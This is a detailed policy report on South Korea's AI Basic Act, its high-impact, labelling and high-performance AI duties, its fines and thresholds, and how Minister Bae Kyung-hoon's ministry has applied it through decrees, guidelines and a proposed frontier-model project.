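# Bae Kyung-hoon on the safety and trust duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act

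## The Act and the minister who applies it

South Korea's Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust (the AI Basic Act) supports the country's AI industry and also places safety and transparency duties on it. Many English translations call it the "Framework Act" instead. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry") both promotes the industry and enforces the Act. Bae Kyung-hoon, who came from LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, has been its minister since July 2025 and is now also Deputy Prime Minister.

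Firms find the Act burdensome, and civil society groups think it protects people too little, according to Lee's (2026) *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a review for the Stimson Center, a US think tank. Much therefore depends on how Bae's ministry uses the discretion the text leaves it.

### From bill to law

Lawmakers had been trying to write a general AI law since July 2020, and eventually merged 19 bills into one text, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024). The Assembly's science committee approved it on 26 November 2024, the judiciary committee on 17 December and the full chamber on 26 December. During those weeks, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The bill still passed with overwhelming support from both main parties, as the law professor Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

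The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, which left a year to prepare. Firms could do little in the first six months because the Assembly had left many thresholds and procedures to an enforcement decree that the ministry had not yet written. The ministry planned to publish drafts by the end of June 2025 but missed that date. On 8 September it presented a first draft to the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy. On 17 September it added draft notices and guidelines and began collecting opinions on the whole package. It released a revised draft for formal comment on 12 November, with a deadline of 22 December.

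That left one month between the end of the comment period and the day the duties began. In December, Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports young companies, surveyed 101 Korean AI startups and found that 98% did not feel ready to comply. A survey by a startup support group was unlikely to find enthusiasm, but the timetable makes the result believable.

The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. Part of the amendment came into force with the Act, and the rest was due to follow on 21 July 2026. Most of it promotes AI. The law firm Shin & Kim explains in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) that public bodies, for instance, must give AI products priority consideration when they buy, and that the state may help pay for AI services for people who have trouble using them. A further amendment, reported in October by 이 (2026) in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터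 연계·개방 의무화*, requires AI training data from government projects to be shared through a public data hub.

Proposals to change the duties are still bills and drafts, and some would tighten the rules while others would relax them. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the Assembly filed nine amendment bills. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models, and another would exempt simple AI-assisted edits, such as colour correction, from labelling (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). On 6 November the strategy committee decided that the government will amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before it writes new ones, except in defence and security, which the Act does not cover and which will get separate legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

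### Promotion and regulation in one statute

Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness" (CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

Korean lawmakers often say that 80 to 90% of the Act is promotion rather than restriction. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles (KLRI, 2026) allows a rough check. The Act has 46 articles after the January 2026 amendment. Six of them (13%), Articles 31 to 36, contain the duties on firms. The chapter on technology and industry has 17 (37%), and most of the rest cover definitions, committees, ethics principles and procedure. The lawmakers' figure is right only if everything other than those duties counts as promotion. Counting articles also doesn't measure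 their effect on firms, since one article on risk management can cost a firm more than it gains from ten articles on subsidies.

The main argument of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, against the Act is that it combines strategy, industrial policy and regulation in one statute. In *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), Sejin Kim credits Korea with being the first country to do this. She approves of the strategy and most of the industrial policy but thinks the regulation is blunt, and she fears that it will undermine the other two because they share a statute. This fear seems overstated, since the Assembly has since amended the promotional side without changing the law's basic design and could amend Articles 31 to 36 in the same way.

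The minister who must make Korea an AI power also decides whether to investigate the companies that are supposed to get it there, and this combination of tasks is harder to undo. Kim's institutional worry is instead that the strategy committee has too much say over regulation. Under Article 8, the committee may recommend a change to a law or system, and the ministry concerned must then draw up a plan to carry it out. She would leave rules for medicine or finance to the ministries that know those fields.

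### Whom the Act binds

The duties fall on what the Act calls AI business operators, which may be companies, other organisations, individuals or government agencies. Development operators develop AI and provide it to others, while utilization operators offer products or services that run on a developer's AI. One company can be both. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of development operators, and Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company with a writing service built on AI models, as a likely example of a utilization operator. The law firm Cooley warns that the two categories do not correspond to "provider" and "deployer" in the EU's AI Act, so a company cannot assume that its European classification carries over.

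The Act places no duties on users. On Shin & Kim's reading, a studio that makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it as its own content is a user, so the Act does not require it to label the video. The Act also recognises "affected persons", people whose life, safety or basic rights an AI product significantly affects, such as a job applicant scored by an employer's software. It entitles them to protection and, where feasible, an explanation.

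The Act applies to foreign operators whose systems affect users or markets in Korea, but not to AI that serves only national defence or security.

Four duties matter most in what follows:

- An operator of high-impact AI, meaning AI in a listed field such as health care, hiring or lending that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights, must manage the risks, explain results, protect users and keep a human in charge.
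- Under the labelling duty, an operator must tell users in advance that they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, and must mark generated output as such.
- An operator of high-performance AI, which means a system whose training took at least 10^26 computing operations and which meets the decree's other criteria, must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry.
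- A foreign operator above certain size thresholds that has no office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative there.

### What the minister may do

The minister's mildest power is to confirm whether an AI system is high-impact. Every operator must first judge this itself, but if it is unsure, it can send the ministry a description of the service and ask. The November 2025 draft of the decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer, which it could extend once by another 30 days if it gave reasons in writing.

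Shin & Kim explain that under Article 40 the minister may investigate after learning of or suspecting a violation, or after receiving a report or complaint. Officials can then demand data and inspect premises. ITIF objected that the Act does not limit which data they may demand. The draft decree, however, gave the ministry grounds not to investigate, for example when it already has enough evidence or when a complaint serves an improper purpose.

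If the investigation confirms a violation, the minister can order the operator to correct it. According to Cooley, the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety.

Last come the fines. The maximum under Article 43 is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, and there are three grounds for one: failing to tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and failing to obey a corrective order. Unmarked output is not on that list, and neither is poor risk management of a high-impact system. In those cases, as the guide to the Act by Shin & Kim sets out, the minister's remedy is a corrective order, and a fine can follow only if the operator ignores it. (Article 42 does provide for prison, up to three years, but for people who leak companies' confidential information after learning it through work under the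 Act.)

Lee compares the sum with the EU's maximum of 35 million euros, roughly two thousand times as much, and reasonably doubts that 30 million won matters to a medium-sized or large company. An order to suspend a service would hurt far more, but the Act's penalty for defying one is also 30 million won. The remaining pressure to comply comes from publicity and from most companies' wish to stay on good terms with a ministry that also hands out support. The ministry is not imposing fines for now, because it has declared a guidance period of at least a year from January 2026.

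### Bae Kyung-hoon

Bae headed LG AI Research when President Lee Jae-myung's new government nominated him in June 2025. He came from a company that develops AI, the kind of business the Act places duties on. The government chose a former head of Naver for another ministry at the same time. The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyung Hoon* noted concern that such AI-centred appointments might harm basic science and telecommunications.

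In his opening remarks at his confirmation hearing on 14 July, Bae promised to concentrate the nation's capabilities on building an AI ecosystem, so that Korea could become one of the top three AI powers (Financial News, *Candidate for Minister Baek Kyung-hoon*, 2025, which misspells his name). When a lawmaker asked about the AI Basic Act, he said he supported revising it, even before it took effect, to suspend the provision on fines (Yoo, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*, 2025). No earlier statement by him on regulating AI has been found, including from his years at LG.

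Bae took office on 17 July, and by late October he was also Deputy Prime Minister. In May 2026 Bae, until then a part-time vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, took over running it after the standing vice-chair had resigned to run in a by-election, according to 이 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리, 국가AI전략위도 이끈다…컨트롤타워 공백 차단*. For a time, he led both the ministry that enforces the Act and the body that can recommend changes to it. By November the committee had a standing vice-chair again, Ha Jung-woo.

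The policy of light regulation predates Bae, however. The Assembly passed the Act while his predecessor, Yoo Sang-im, was minister. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* records that the minister at the time reaffirmed a policy of minimum regulation in April 2025, three months before Bae's hearing. Bae argued more urgently for speed. At a press conference in July 2026, after a year in office, he warned that Korea could become dependent on foreign companies without AI of its own. When regulation came up, he spoke of relaxing it so that companies could share data for training robots. 서 (2026) reported these remarks in *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과*.

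### His words, the ministry's words and the ministry's decisions

Much of what circulates in English as Bae's opinion comes from press releases, which are poor evidence of what a minister thinks. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's release of 12 November 2025, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, he calls the decree an "institutional cornerstone" for Korea's place among the world's top three AI powers. The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported the line as something Bae "stated", in a translation that changed the top three to "a global leader in AI". His predecessor, Yoo Sang-im, had already hailed the Act as a milestone on the way to the same top three in the ministry's release of December 2024. Bae no doubt shares the ambition, since he voiced it at his hearing, but a line used by two ministers in a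 row is better evidence of government policy than of either man's judgement.

Bae's own words deserve more weight. The best example is his social media post of 16 September 2026, in which he argued that AI needs "speed responsibility", fast development with safeguards to match, rather than a slowdown. *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'* (안, 2026) quotes the post at length. His answers in parliament are also his own, though the questions shape them. On 29 October 2025 the lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a pressed him to spare startups both investigations and fines for about three years. He did not commit to three years, but replied that startups did feel "significant pressure" over investigations and that the ministry was considering a grace period, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

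The ministry's decisions determine what companies must do. Bae is responsible for these decisions, but officials prepare them and often explain them too. When the ministry announced on 21 January 2026 that the Act would take effect the next day, Digital Today quoted Kim Kyung-man, the director general for AI policy. Kim, not Bae, said that the Act "is not regulation" but a benchmark.

At his hearing, Bae supported changing the law to suspend the fines. The ministry under him left Article 43, which sets the fines, unchanged and instead announced a guidance period, which it can end without asking the Assembly. It is unclear from the decision alone whether Bae changed his mind or settled for what the ministry could do on its own.

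## High-impact AI and the labelling of AI output

The AI Basic Act gives the ministry the most discretion over two duties, those on high-impact AI and on labelling. Much of their detail comes from the ministry's non-binding guidelines on interpreting the law, as the law firm ZwillGen notes in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry can also change these guidelines quickly. It adopted a revised guideline on judging high-impact AI on 29 January 2026, a week after the first version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

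Bae's statement on the draft decree, in the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release of 12 November 2025, does not address either duty separately. The release quotes him as promising to gather "diverse opinions from the field" so that the decree would serve industrial development as well as safety and trust. Civil society groups and companies wanted opposite things from the decree.

### The test for high-impact AI

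The definition of high-impact AI in Article 2 contains two conditions: a listed field of use, and a likely significant effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. The Act, which CSET has translated, lists ten fields:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening
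- the main operations of transport systems
- decisions by public bodies about public services
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The government may add fields by decree. In its November draft it added none.

For the second condition, the ministry tells operators in its guideline to consider how far a risk reaches, how serious and frequent it is, what happens if the system fails, and how much a person really intervenes. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee explains in its *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) that the draft guideline also let operators consider a system's benefits and its "social acceptability". Two careful companies could easily reach different answers on that basis.

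Hiring shows how the conditions work together. In a column published by 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, the lawyer Lee Keun-woo compares a tool that catches spelling mistakes in CVs with one that scores and ranks applicants. Both meet the first condition because hiring is on the list, even if the employer's own business is car parts. Only the ranking tool meets the second, because it in effect decides who drops out, while the spelling checker helps a recruiter.

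Lee Keun-woo doubts that it would help an employer to argue that a person takes the final decision if the recruiter simply copies the ranking. A screen with only an approve button could even count against the company, because it would be evidence that the human check was a formality. Tools are harder to classify when a recruiter weighs their score along with other factors, because someone would have to establish how much the score influenced the outcome. The lawyer Kang Ji-won of Bae, Kim & Lee told a seminar that the criteria for this are unclear, as 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

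### Asking the ministry

Under Article 33, operators must first judge for themselves whether their systems are high-impact. Lee Keun-woo advises them to write down their reasons even when they decide a system is not, since otherwise they cannot prove that they reviewed it. The ministry opened an online desk for confirmation requests when the Act took effect. A request includes a description of the product and an outline of the training data. A separate support desk gives free advice but does not rule on a system's status.

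Under the draft decree, the ministry had to answer within 30 days, or 60 at most. An operator that disagreed with the answer had ten days to ask for a second review, according to CCIA, a US technology trade association that commented on the September 2025 version. The ministry then had to consult an expert committee and reply within another 30 days, so the whole procedure could take up to 100 days.

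CCIA thought this too slow for companies trying to obey the law. It asked for answers within, for example, 15 days for systems unlikely to be high-impact. Failing that, it wanted immunity for a company that reasonably judges its system not to be high-impact and launches it while waiting. The ministry kept the 30-day limits in its November draft. A fast track would do the public little harm, but immunity would let a company run a system that turns out to be high-impact for up to three months without the safeguards.

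### What the operator must do

Article 34 gives the operator of a high-impact system five tasks, and the draft decree filled in their content:

- **Risk management.** The operator draws up and runs a plan, with internal policies and an organisation to carry it out.
- **Explanation.** As far as the technology allows, it prepares to explain the system's final result, the main criteria behind that result and the data that trained the system.
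- **User protection.** It sets up measures to protect users and puts them into practice.
- **Human oversight.** It puts a person in charge of supervising the system and gives that person's name and contact details.
- **Records.** It documents the other four tasks and keeps the documents for five years.

The company that sells the ranking tool would therefore have to be ready to explain which criteria put one applicant above another. The ministry's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, includes a completed example for hiring.

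The draft decree also required operators to post the main points on their websites, leaving out trade secrets. CCIA objected that the Act itself does not require companies to publish their internal risk policies, and proposed that regulators read them in confidence instead. That would protect companies, but a rejected applicant could not check what the seller of the tool had promised to do.

Two provisions in the draft reduce what companies have to do. A company that has already taken the same or similar measures under another law does not have to repeat them. Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* gives the laws on digital medical devices and electronic financial transactions as examples, so a hospital system that meets the medical standards would need no second check. If a developer has carried out the first three tasks, a company that builds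 a service on its system also counts as having complied, unless that company makes a major change to how the system functions.

In its opinion on the draft decree, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to delete this second provision. It argued that companies almost always adapt the AI they buy, and that nobody can tell when an adaptation becomes a major change. It added that only the company running a system knows the conditions of its use well enough to oversee it. BSA largely represents developers, who would do more of the work under the provision, but its point about oversight is sound. The seller of a ranking tool cannot see whether a recruiter at another company reads the applications or just clicks "approve".

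Assessing a system's effect on basic rights is a weaker obligation. The ministry's impact assessment guideline, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), reproduces Article 35, under which operators must only "endeavour" to do the assessment in advance. Public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed, so companies that sell to the state have much more reason to do an assessment than companies that sell only to private employers.

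### Too narrow, or too vague

Civil society groups said the draft decree left the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to *S. Korea*, a report by Sangeun Lee (2025) for the newspaper Hankyung. Their main example was Hyundai Steel, which deployed robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant in August 2025. Critics called the dogs a tool for monitoring workers. The system would probably not count as high-impact, because the government's draft generally left out surveillance technology that does no direct harm to life or physical safety.

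The groups also objected that the government classified hospitals using AI for diagnosis, employers using it for hiring and banks using it for loans as mere users, who have no duties under the Act. In the hiring example, the seller of the ranking tool would have to manage risks and prepare explanations, but the employer that rejects people with it would not have to explain its use of AI. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, describes the ministry's rulemaking on high-impact AI as "tweaking who protects whom". Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, added that the Korean Act bans no uses of AI, whereas the EU bans some, such as emotion recognition at work.

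The government answered that it would put promotion ahead of regulation. In its November release, the ministry said it had chosen the minimum necessary requirements, given international trends and the growth of Korea's AI industry. This explains why the ministry kept the class small, but it doesn't address the complaint about employers and banks. A duty to tell rejected applicants that AI scored their applications would put little burden on employers and would hardly slow down AI developers.

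Companies complained of vagueness instead. 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about how to judge whether a system is high-impact. Enquiries can reflect diligence as well as confusion, but lawyers disagree about the same points. Lee Keun-woo thinks promotions and insurance underwriting may count as high-impact, because the Act mentions hiring and loans only as examples. Kang regards insurance pricing, automated investment and personnel decisions other than hiring as open questions.

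Kang's most telling example is a lender that screens applicants with AI it built itself. The lender could argue that it isn't an AI business operator because it provides customers with loans, not AI. On that reading, no company would have the duties, and the applicant might never learn that AI had been involved. Kang did not claim that the law exempts such lenders, but wanted the government to rule the reading out. Kang, a business lawyer worried about predictability, had identified much the same gap as the civil society groups. Their criticisms that the list of fields is narrow and that its boundary is unclear are compatible.

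The ministry has responded to companies with advice and more guidance. In November 2025 it promised consulting, help with the cost of assessments and detailed guidelines. In September 2026 it began revising the guidelines on operators' duties and on confirming whether a system is high-impact, to reduce confusion in fields such as health care and transport. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish by the end of June, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The minimum guidance period on fines also ends in January 2027, so companies may not get the clearer criteria until fines become possible, or later.

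Bae spoke about the revision only in general terms, stressing responsible development over slowing down, as Seoul Shinmun reported in *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). He made the same argument in a social media post that week. A lender or a hospital cannot tell from this which uses of AI count as high-impact. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that the criteria for "significant impact" belong in the Act or in a binding decree, because people judge significance differently depending on their point of view. A better guideline would help companies that want to comply, but it could not bind a company that prefers a different interpretation.

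A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers would widen the high-impact class to include AI that significantly affects decisions on workers' postings, tasks and personnel management, as 안 reported. This would settle Kang's question about personnel decisions beyond hiring. It might still not cover the robot dogs at Dangjin, since a machine that only monitors workers makes no decision about them. The bill would cover such a system once managers used its recordings to assign or discipline people.

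### Who must label, and how

Besides advance notice to users and a mark on generated output, Article 31 requires operators to disclose clearly when AI made a sound, image or video that people could mistake for reality, including deepfakes.

All three obligations fall only on operators. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains in 이 (2026), *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a shop that connects a language model to its customer service chatbot is an operator, but a company whose staff summarise internal documents with AI is not one for that reason alone. The rules also make exceptions where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

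Computer games are a harder case. The lawyer Jeong Ho-seon told game companies at an event, covered by 문 (2026) in *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"*, that a studio that draws its artwork with a commercial AI tool may be just a user. If the game contains characters that generate their lines with AI, the studio becomes an operator and must inform players. Jeong thought that a general notice on the loading screen or in the terms of service would be enough, and that marking every screenshot would be excessive. The ministry could disagree.

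The ministry's transparency guideline allows flexible labelling inside a service but requires a clear mark on content that leaves it, according to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*. For ordinary output, the operator can choose between a mark that people can perceive and one that only machines can read, such as metadata in the file. If it chooses a machine-readable mark, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or by voice, that AI generated the content.

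Under the draft decree of September 2025, a machine-readable mark alone would have been enough. The ministry added the extra notice in November, and BSA asked it to return to the earlier draft. BSA argued that the notice duplicates the mark and undermines C2PA, an international standard for recording where a file came from. It also asked what "at least once" means in a long conversation with a chatbot, and warned that users would tire of constant notices and stop reading them. Bae had promised to listen to people in the field, but in September 2026 the guideline still required the notice. The ministry had the stronger argument, because someone who just looks at a picture can't see its metadata, and a single notice is a small burden. But BSA is right that the ministry should specify when a new conversation begins.

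Operators must give deepfakes a label that people can clearly recognise. They must also consider the age and physical condition of their users, which presumably means that a small caption is not enough for people who cannot see it well. Under the November draft, an operator that labels a deepfake this way does not have to add the ordinary mark for generated output.

Someone who makes a fake video with a tool that properly labels it, then removes the label and posts the video, is a user and breaks no duty under the Act. The social network or streaming service that spreads the video has no labelling duty either. In November 2026, Park Ji-yeon, also of Bae, Kim & Lee, called for a separate law on platforms because of this gap, as 홍 (2026) reported in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백*.

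### Two bills on labelling

Kim Woo-young of the governing Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers proposed in July 2026 to exempt simple editing help from labelling. BSA had asked for a similar exemption for edits such as adjusting brightness, removing noise or blurring a number plate. It limited its request to edits that do not substantially change the content's meaning, and noted that the EU's AI Act has a comparable exception. Kim's bill, as 안 describes it, also counts generating a background as simple editing. That goes too far without BSA's limit, because a new background can make a politician appear to be at a meeting they never attended.

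The other bill, from Ahn Cheol-soo of the opposition People Power Party, would have developers add machine-readable marks and companies that build services on their AI add marks that users can recognise. At present the Act gives both kinds of company the same duty without saying who does what. An unnamed legal expert quoted by 조 wanted to give developers the duty, since they have the technical means to embed invisible marks. CCIA had wanted to put it on the service companies alone, because they decide how users see the output, and BSA would have put the duty to disclose deepfakes on whoever publishes them.

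Each proposal shifts the work to someone else, but Ahn's at least assigns each task to a company that can do it. It also keeps an invisible mark in the file when the content leaves the service. A platform could later detect this mark, but the bill would not require any platform to look for it. The bill was still before the Assembly's committee in late September.

### Who pays for errors by "AI for All"

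Risk management and labelling do not compensate people when AI gets something wrong. On 23 October 2026, during the Assembly's audit of the ministry, Kim Jang-gyeom of the People Power Party asked Bae who would pay for errors made by "AI for All" (모두의 AI), a state-backed AI service that the government was due to launch in December. Kim gave the example of an elderly person given wrong information about how to claim the basic pension. 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나*, reported the exchange.

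Kim pointed out that several companies jointly run the service using several AI models, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible. The National Assembly Research Service had concluded that the state could hardly compensate users directly, yet the service's name and the government's leading role might make people expect it to. Bae replied that a company provides the service to users, however many models it uses, and promised to clarify the division of responsibility among the participating companies. Kim asked for a written plan.

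Under Bae's answer, the pensioner can turn to the company that provides the service. He did not say how a claim against the company would work, or what would happen if it blamed the maker of the model. The high-impact duties might not help. A chatbot that explains how to claim a pension does not decide the claim, so it probably falls outside the listed field of public decisions, even though a wrong answer could cost someone months of income.

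Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the seminar in November that the Act deals too little with compensation and with how developers and the companies running their AI should share liability. For example, a model may work properly when delivered but develop a fault after an update. Jeong proposed keeping records that investigators can use to reconstruct an accident, and working out how existing liability law and insurance should apply. But he wanted the government to study the social and economic effects of any new rule before legislating.

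## The largest models, foreign firms and the AI Safety Institute

The duties on high-impact AI depend on what a company uses AI for, while the safety duties on high-performance AI in Article 32 and the rule on domestic representatives in Article 36 depend mainly on size. The AI Safety Institute studies the risks that Article 32 is meant to reduce, but the minister enforces the article.

### The threshold for high-performance AI

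Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists the final decree's three criteria for high-performance AI. The system's training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers), it uses cutting-edge AI technology, and it is likely to have a widespread and significant effect on basic rights. A system must meet all three, as Digital Today reported, so the duties in Article 32 do not apply to one below the computation threshold, however dangerous it is.

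The threshold is based on the total number of operations in a training run, which is easy to confuse with the computer's speed. Lee mistakenly gives it as 10^26 operations per second, a speed at which a computer would complete a training run of that size in one second. Lee also complains that the new term "high-performance" adds to the confusion over "high-impact".

Developers usually estimate the total with a simple formula: computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

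6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is 90% of the threshold, so the developer would have no duties under Article 32. The same model would reach the threshold if it were trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens.

Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion for each token, the total would fall to 9 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold.

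According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the ministry's draft guidelines of September 2025 accepted statistical estimates and hardware logs as well as theoretical estimates like this one. With logs, an operator multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, 30,000 chips each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach the threshold in about 97 days. The methods could give different results for a model close to the threshold, and the developer holds the logs that one of them requires.

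The EU sets its threshold at 10^25, which the model in the example exceeds nine times over. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that Korea took its higher figure from a US national security memorandum. At that time no Korean or foreign model met the standard, though the government expected some to do so soon. The ministry does not appear to have named a covered model since. The leading American models have very probably passed 10^26 operations by now, but their developers rarely publish the figures, and the ministry would still have to apply the other two criteria.

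### What the operator of a covered model must do

The operator must assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life and set up a process for monitoring and managing them. The draft notice of September 2025 added deadlines for the operator's reports to the minister. The first would be due within three months of confirmation that the system is covered, with another every year after that. The operator would also have to report within a month of a major change or a new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. According to Baker Botts, operators would also be expected under the drafts to monitor their systems in real time, stop or roll back a faulty release, tell users about it and afterwards analyse what had gone wrong.

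It matters who counts as the operator because a Korean company that offers a service on a foreign model doesn't have the training logs and can do little about risks that arose during training. CCIA asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers more precisely from those of companies that build services on their models.

These duties do not require anyone to approve a model before its release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the US developer Anthropic, proposed checkpoints at which outsiders would test AI as it reached certain levels of ability. 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, sees the same basic concern behind the Korean law. In practice the two differ greatly, because the Korean duty applies once a model reaches a set amount of computation and leaves the assessment to the company. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a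 company that neglects this duty risks a fine only if it ignores a corrective order, as with the high-impact duties.

On the day the Act took effect, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials called the safety duty for such models a world first. That claim is hard to defend, because the EU's duties on its largest models had applied since August 2025.

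### Computation as a measure of danger

ITIF wants the Assembly to remove the threshold, arguing that computation does not reliably predict risk. It wants the AI Safety Institute to test AI systems in high-impact fields after release, track failures and publish its findings.

The criticism is partly right. The other two criteria exclude large but harmless systems, but the decree doesn't cover a small model that is very good at breaking into computers. With testing after release, the public may encounter faults before testers find them. A developer can estimate how much computation it will use before training begins, so the threshold is useful as an early trigger, even if it shouldn't be the only one.

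A bill that Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other lawmakers filed on 3 August 2026 would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, whatever their size. The sponsors argue, according to 안, that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no proper system for high-risk models. Their argument leaves out Article 32, but that article does have a gap, because its third criterion concerns basic rights rather than security. Baker Botts described the September 2025 drafts as also covering systems "otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". The final decree does not provide for such designation, and the bill would in effect add it.

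A vague test for designation would give the ministry another broad discretionary power, and companies already complain that the high-impact test is vague. A related bill by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 others covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It would require operators to set limits on an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. These duties would also apply to small models, which is sensible because an agent with access to a company's payments can do damage even if its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. No statement by Bae on either bill has been found.

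### Bae's frontier model

No remark by Bae on the threshold or the duties in Article 32 has been found in Korean or English, including from the parliamentary audits of 2025 and 2026. He has said much more about building models large enough to fall under the article.

At his press conference on 20 July 2026, Bae warned about dependence on foreign AI, saying that states would increasingly tend to control frontier models, the most capable ones, "almost like nuclear weapons". According to 서, he asked whether people could keep using today's AI services if these suddenly stopped or became 20 or 100 times as expensive.

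This is a real risk for services that run on a foreign company's computers. It is smaller for open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, because the maker can't switch off those copies or raise their price. Bae noted that Korean industry uses Chinese open-weight models. Companies that rely on them still depend on the makers for new versions, so his argument still applies, but less strongly.

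If frontier models are dangerous enough for states to guard them like nuclear weapons, a Korean one would need strict safeguards too. Bae did not draw this conclusion in the reported remarks, where he used the comparison only to argue that Korea should have such a model.

His example was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, which he said had challenged frontier models at low cost. He proposed that Korea continue its existing project for "independent" foundation models, which are general-purpose models that companies can build services on, and also try to build a frontier model. At another press conference, he said Korea should aim for "a level comparable to those of the US and China" (The Investor's *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed*). In his social media post of 16 September, he promised to prepare the frontier project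 without delay. He wrote that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could affect their economies and security, as 안 reported.

By October the project was priced at about 4.6 trillion won, roughly 3 billion US dollars. At the audit of the ministry on 6 October, Park Jeong-ha of the People Power Party asked who had decided to invest so much public money, and where, and demanded the records. Bae said that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the budget authorities and the presidential office. He added that it was still at the ideas stage and that some of the minutes were not yet in order. When Park asked again, Bae said he would have to consult the other ministries and the presidential office first (서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*). Park's request was fair, since a project with such a specific price should have a record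 of how it was calculated.

Park also complained that the government's AI projects had produced little relative to their publicity. Bae answered that the foundation-model project had strengthened Korea's position as the world's third AI power, and that its next round aimed to come close to the open models used worldwide. He said Korea also needed a frontier model because AI was advancing faster than the government had expected, and because cybersecurity and unsolved problems required one. 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*, reported this exchange.

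Whether the new model would fall under Article 32 depends on how Korea builds it. A model that matched the best American ones would use cutting-edge technology almost by definition, and if millions of people used it, it could easily affect basic rights. But it might not meet the computation threshold. If Korea followed the cheaper approach that Bae admires in Kimi K3, with a model that used 100 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, training would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. That may not be enough for a frontier model, but if it were, the duties in Article 32 would not apply to Korea's most powerful AI.

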